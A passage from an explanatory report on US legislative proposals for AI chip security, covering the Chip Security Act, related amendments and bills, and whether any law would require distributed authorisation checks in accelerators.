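The final text had not appeared by then, and both chambers still had to vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but individual measures can drop out before the vote. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort to remove another chip bill from the package. The deadlines may also have changed since March. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June 2026 proposal to add to the House defence bill, would have had Commerce start an assessment on the day the law took effect.

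### Does any law require distributed checks?

No law or commercial product appears to require an accelerator to have many interacting authorisation checks. The Chip Security Act would not require even one. As Infobae explains, it would help authorities find diverted chips but not switch them off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) specified that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check built into hardware. It is unclear whether the final text will include this clause.

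Before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that Foster planned a broader measure, directing regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That would be an authorisation check, but a single check in firmware might satisfy the requirement.

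Commerce's assessment of stronger mechanisms is more likely to lead to distributed checks, since the definition is broad enough to include them. The July 2025 draft says the assessment should cover the expected cost of tampering with chips or circumventing the mechanisms at scale. If the final Act keeps that item, the government would have to estimate this cost, and nobody has yet published an estimate for security blocks.
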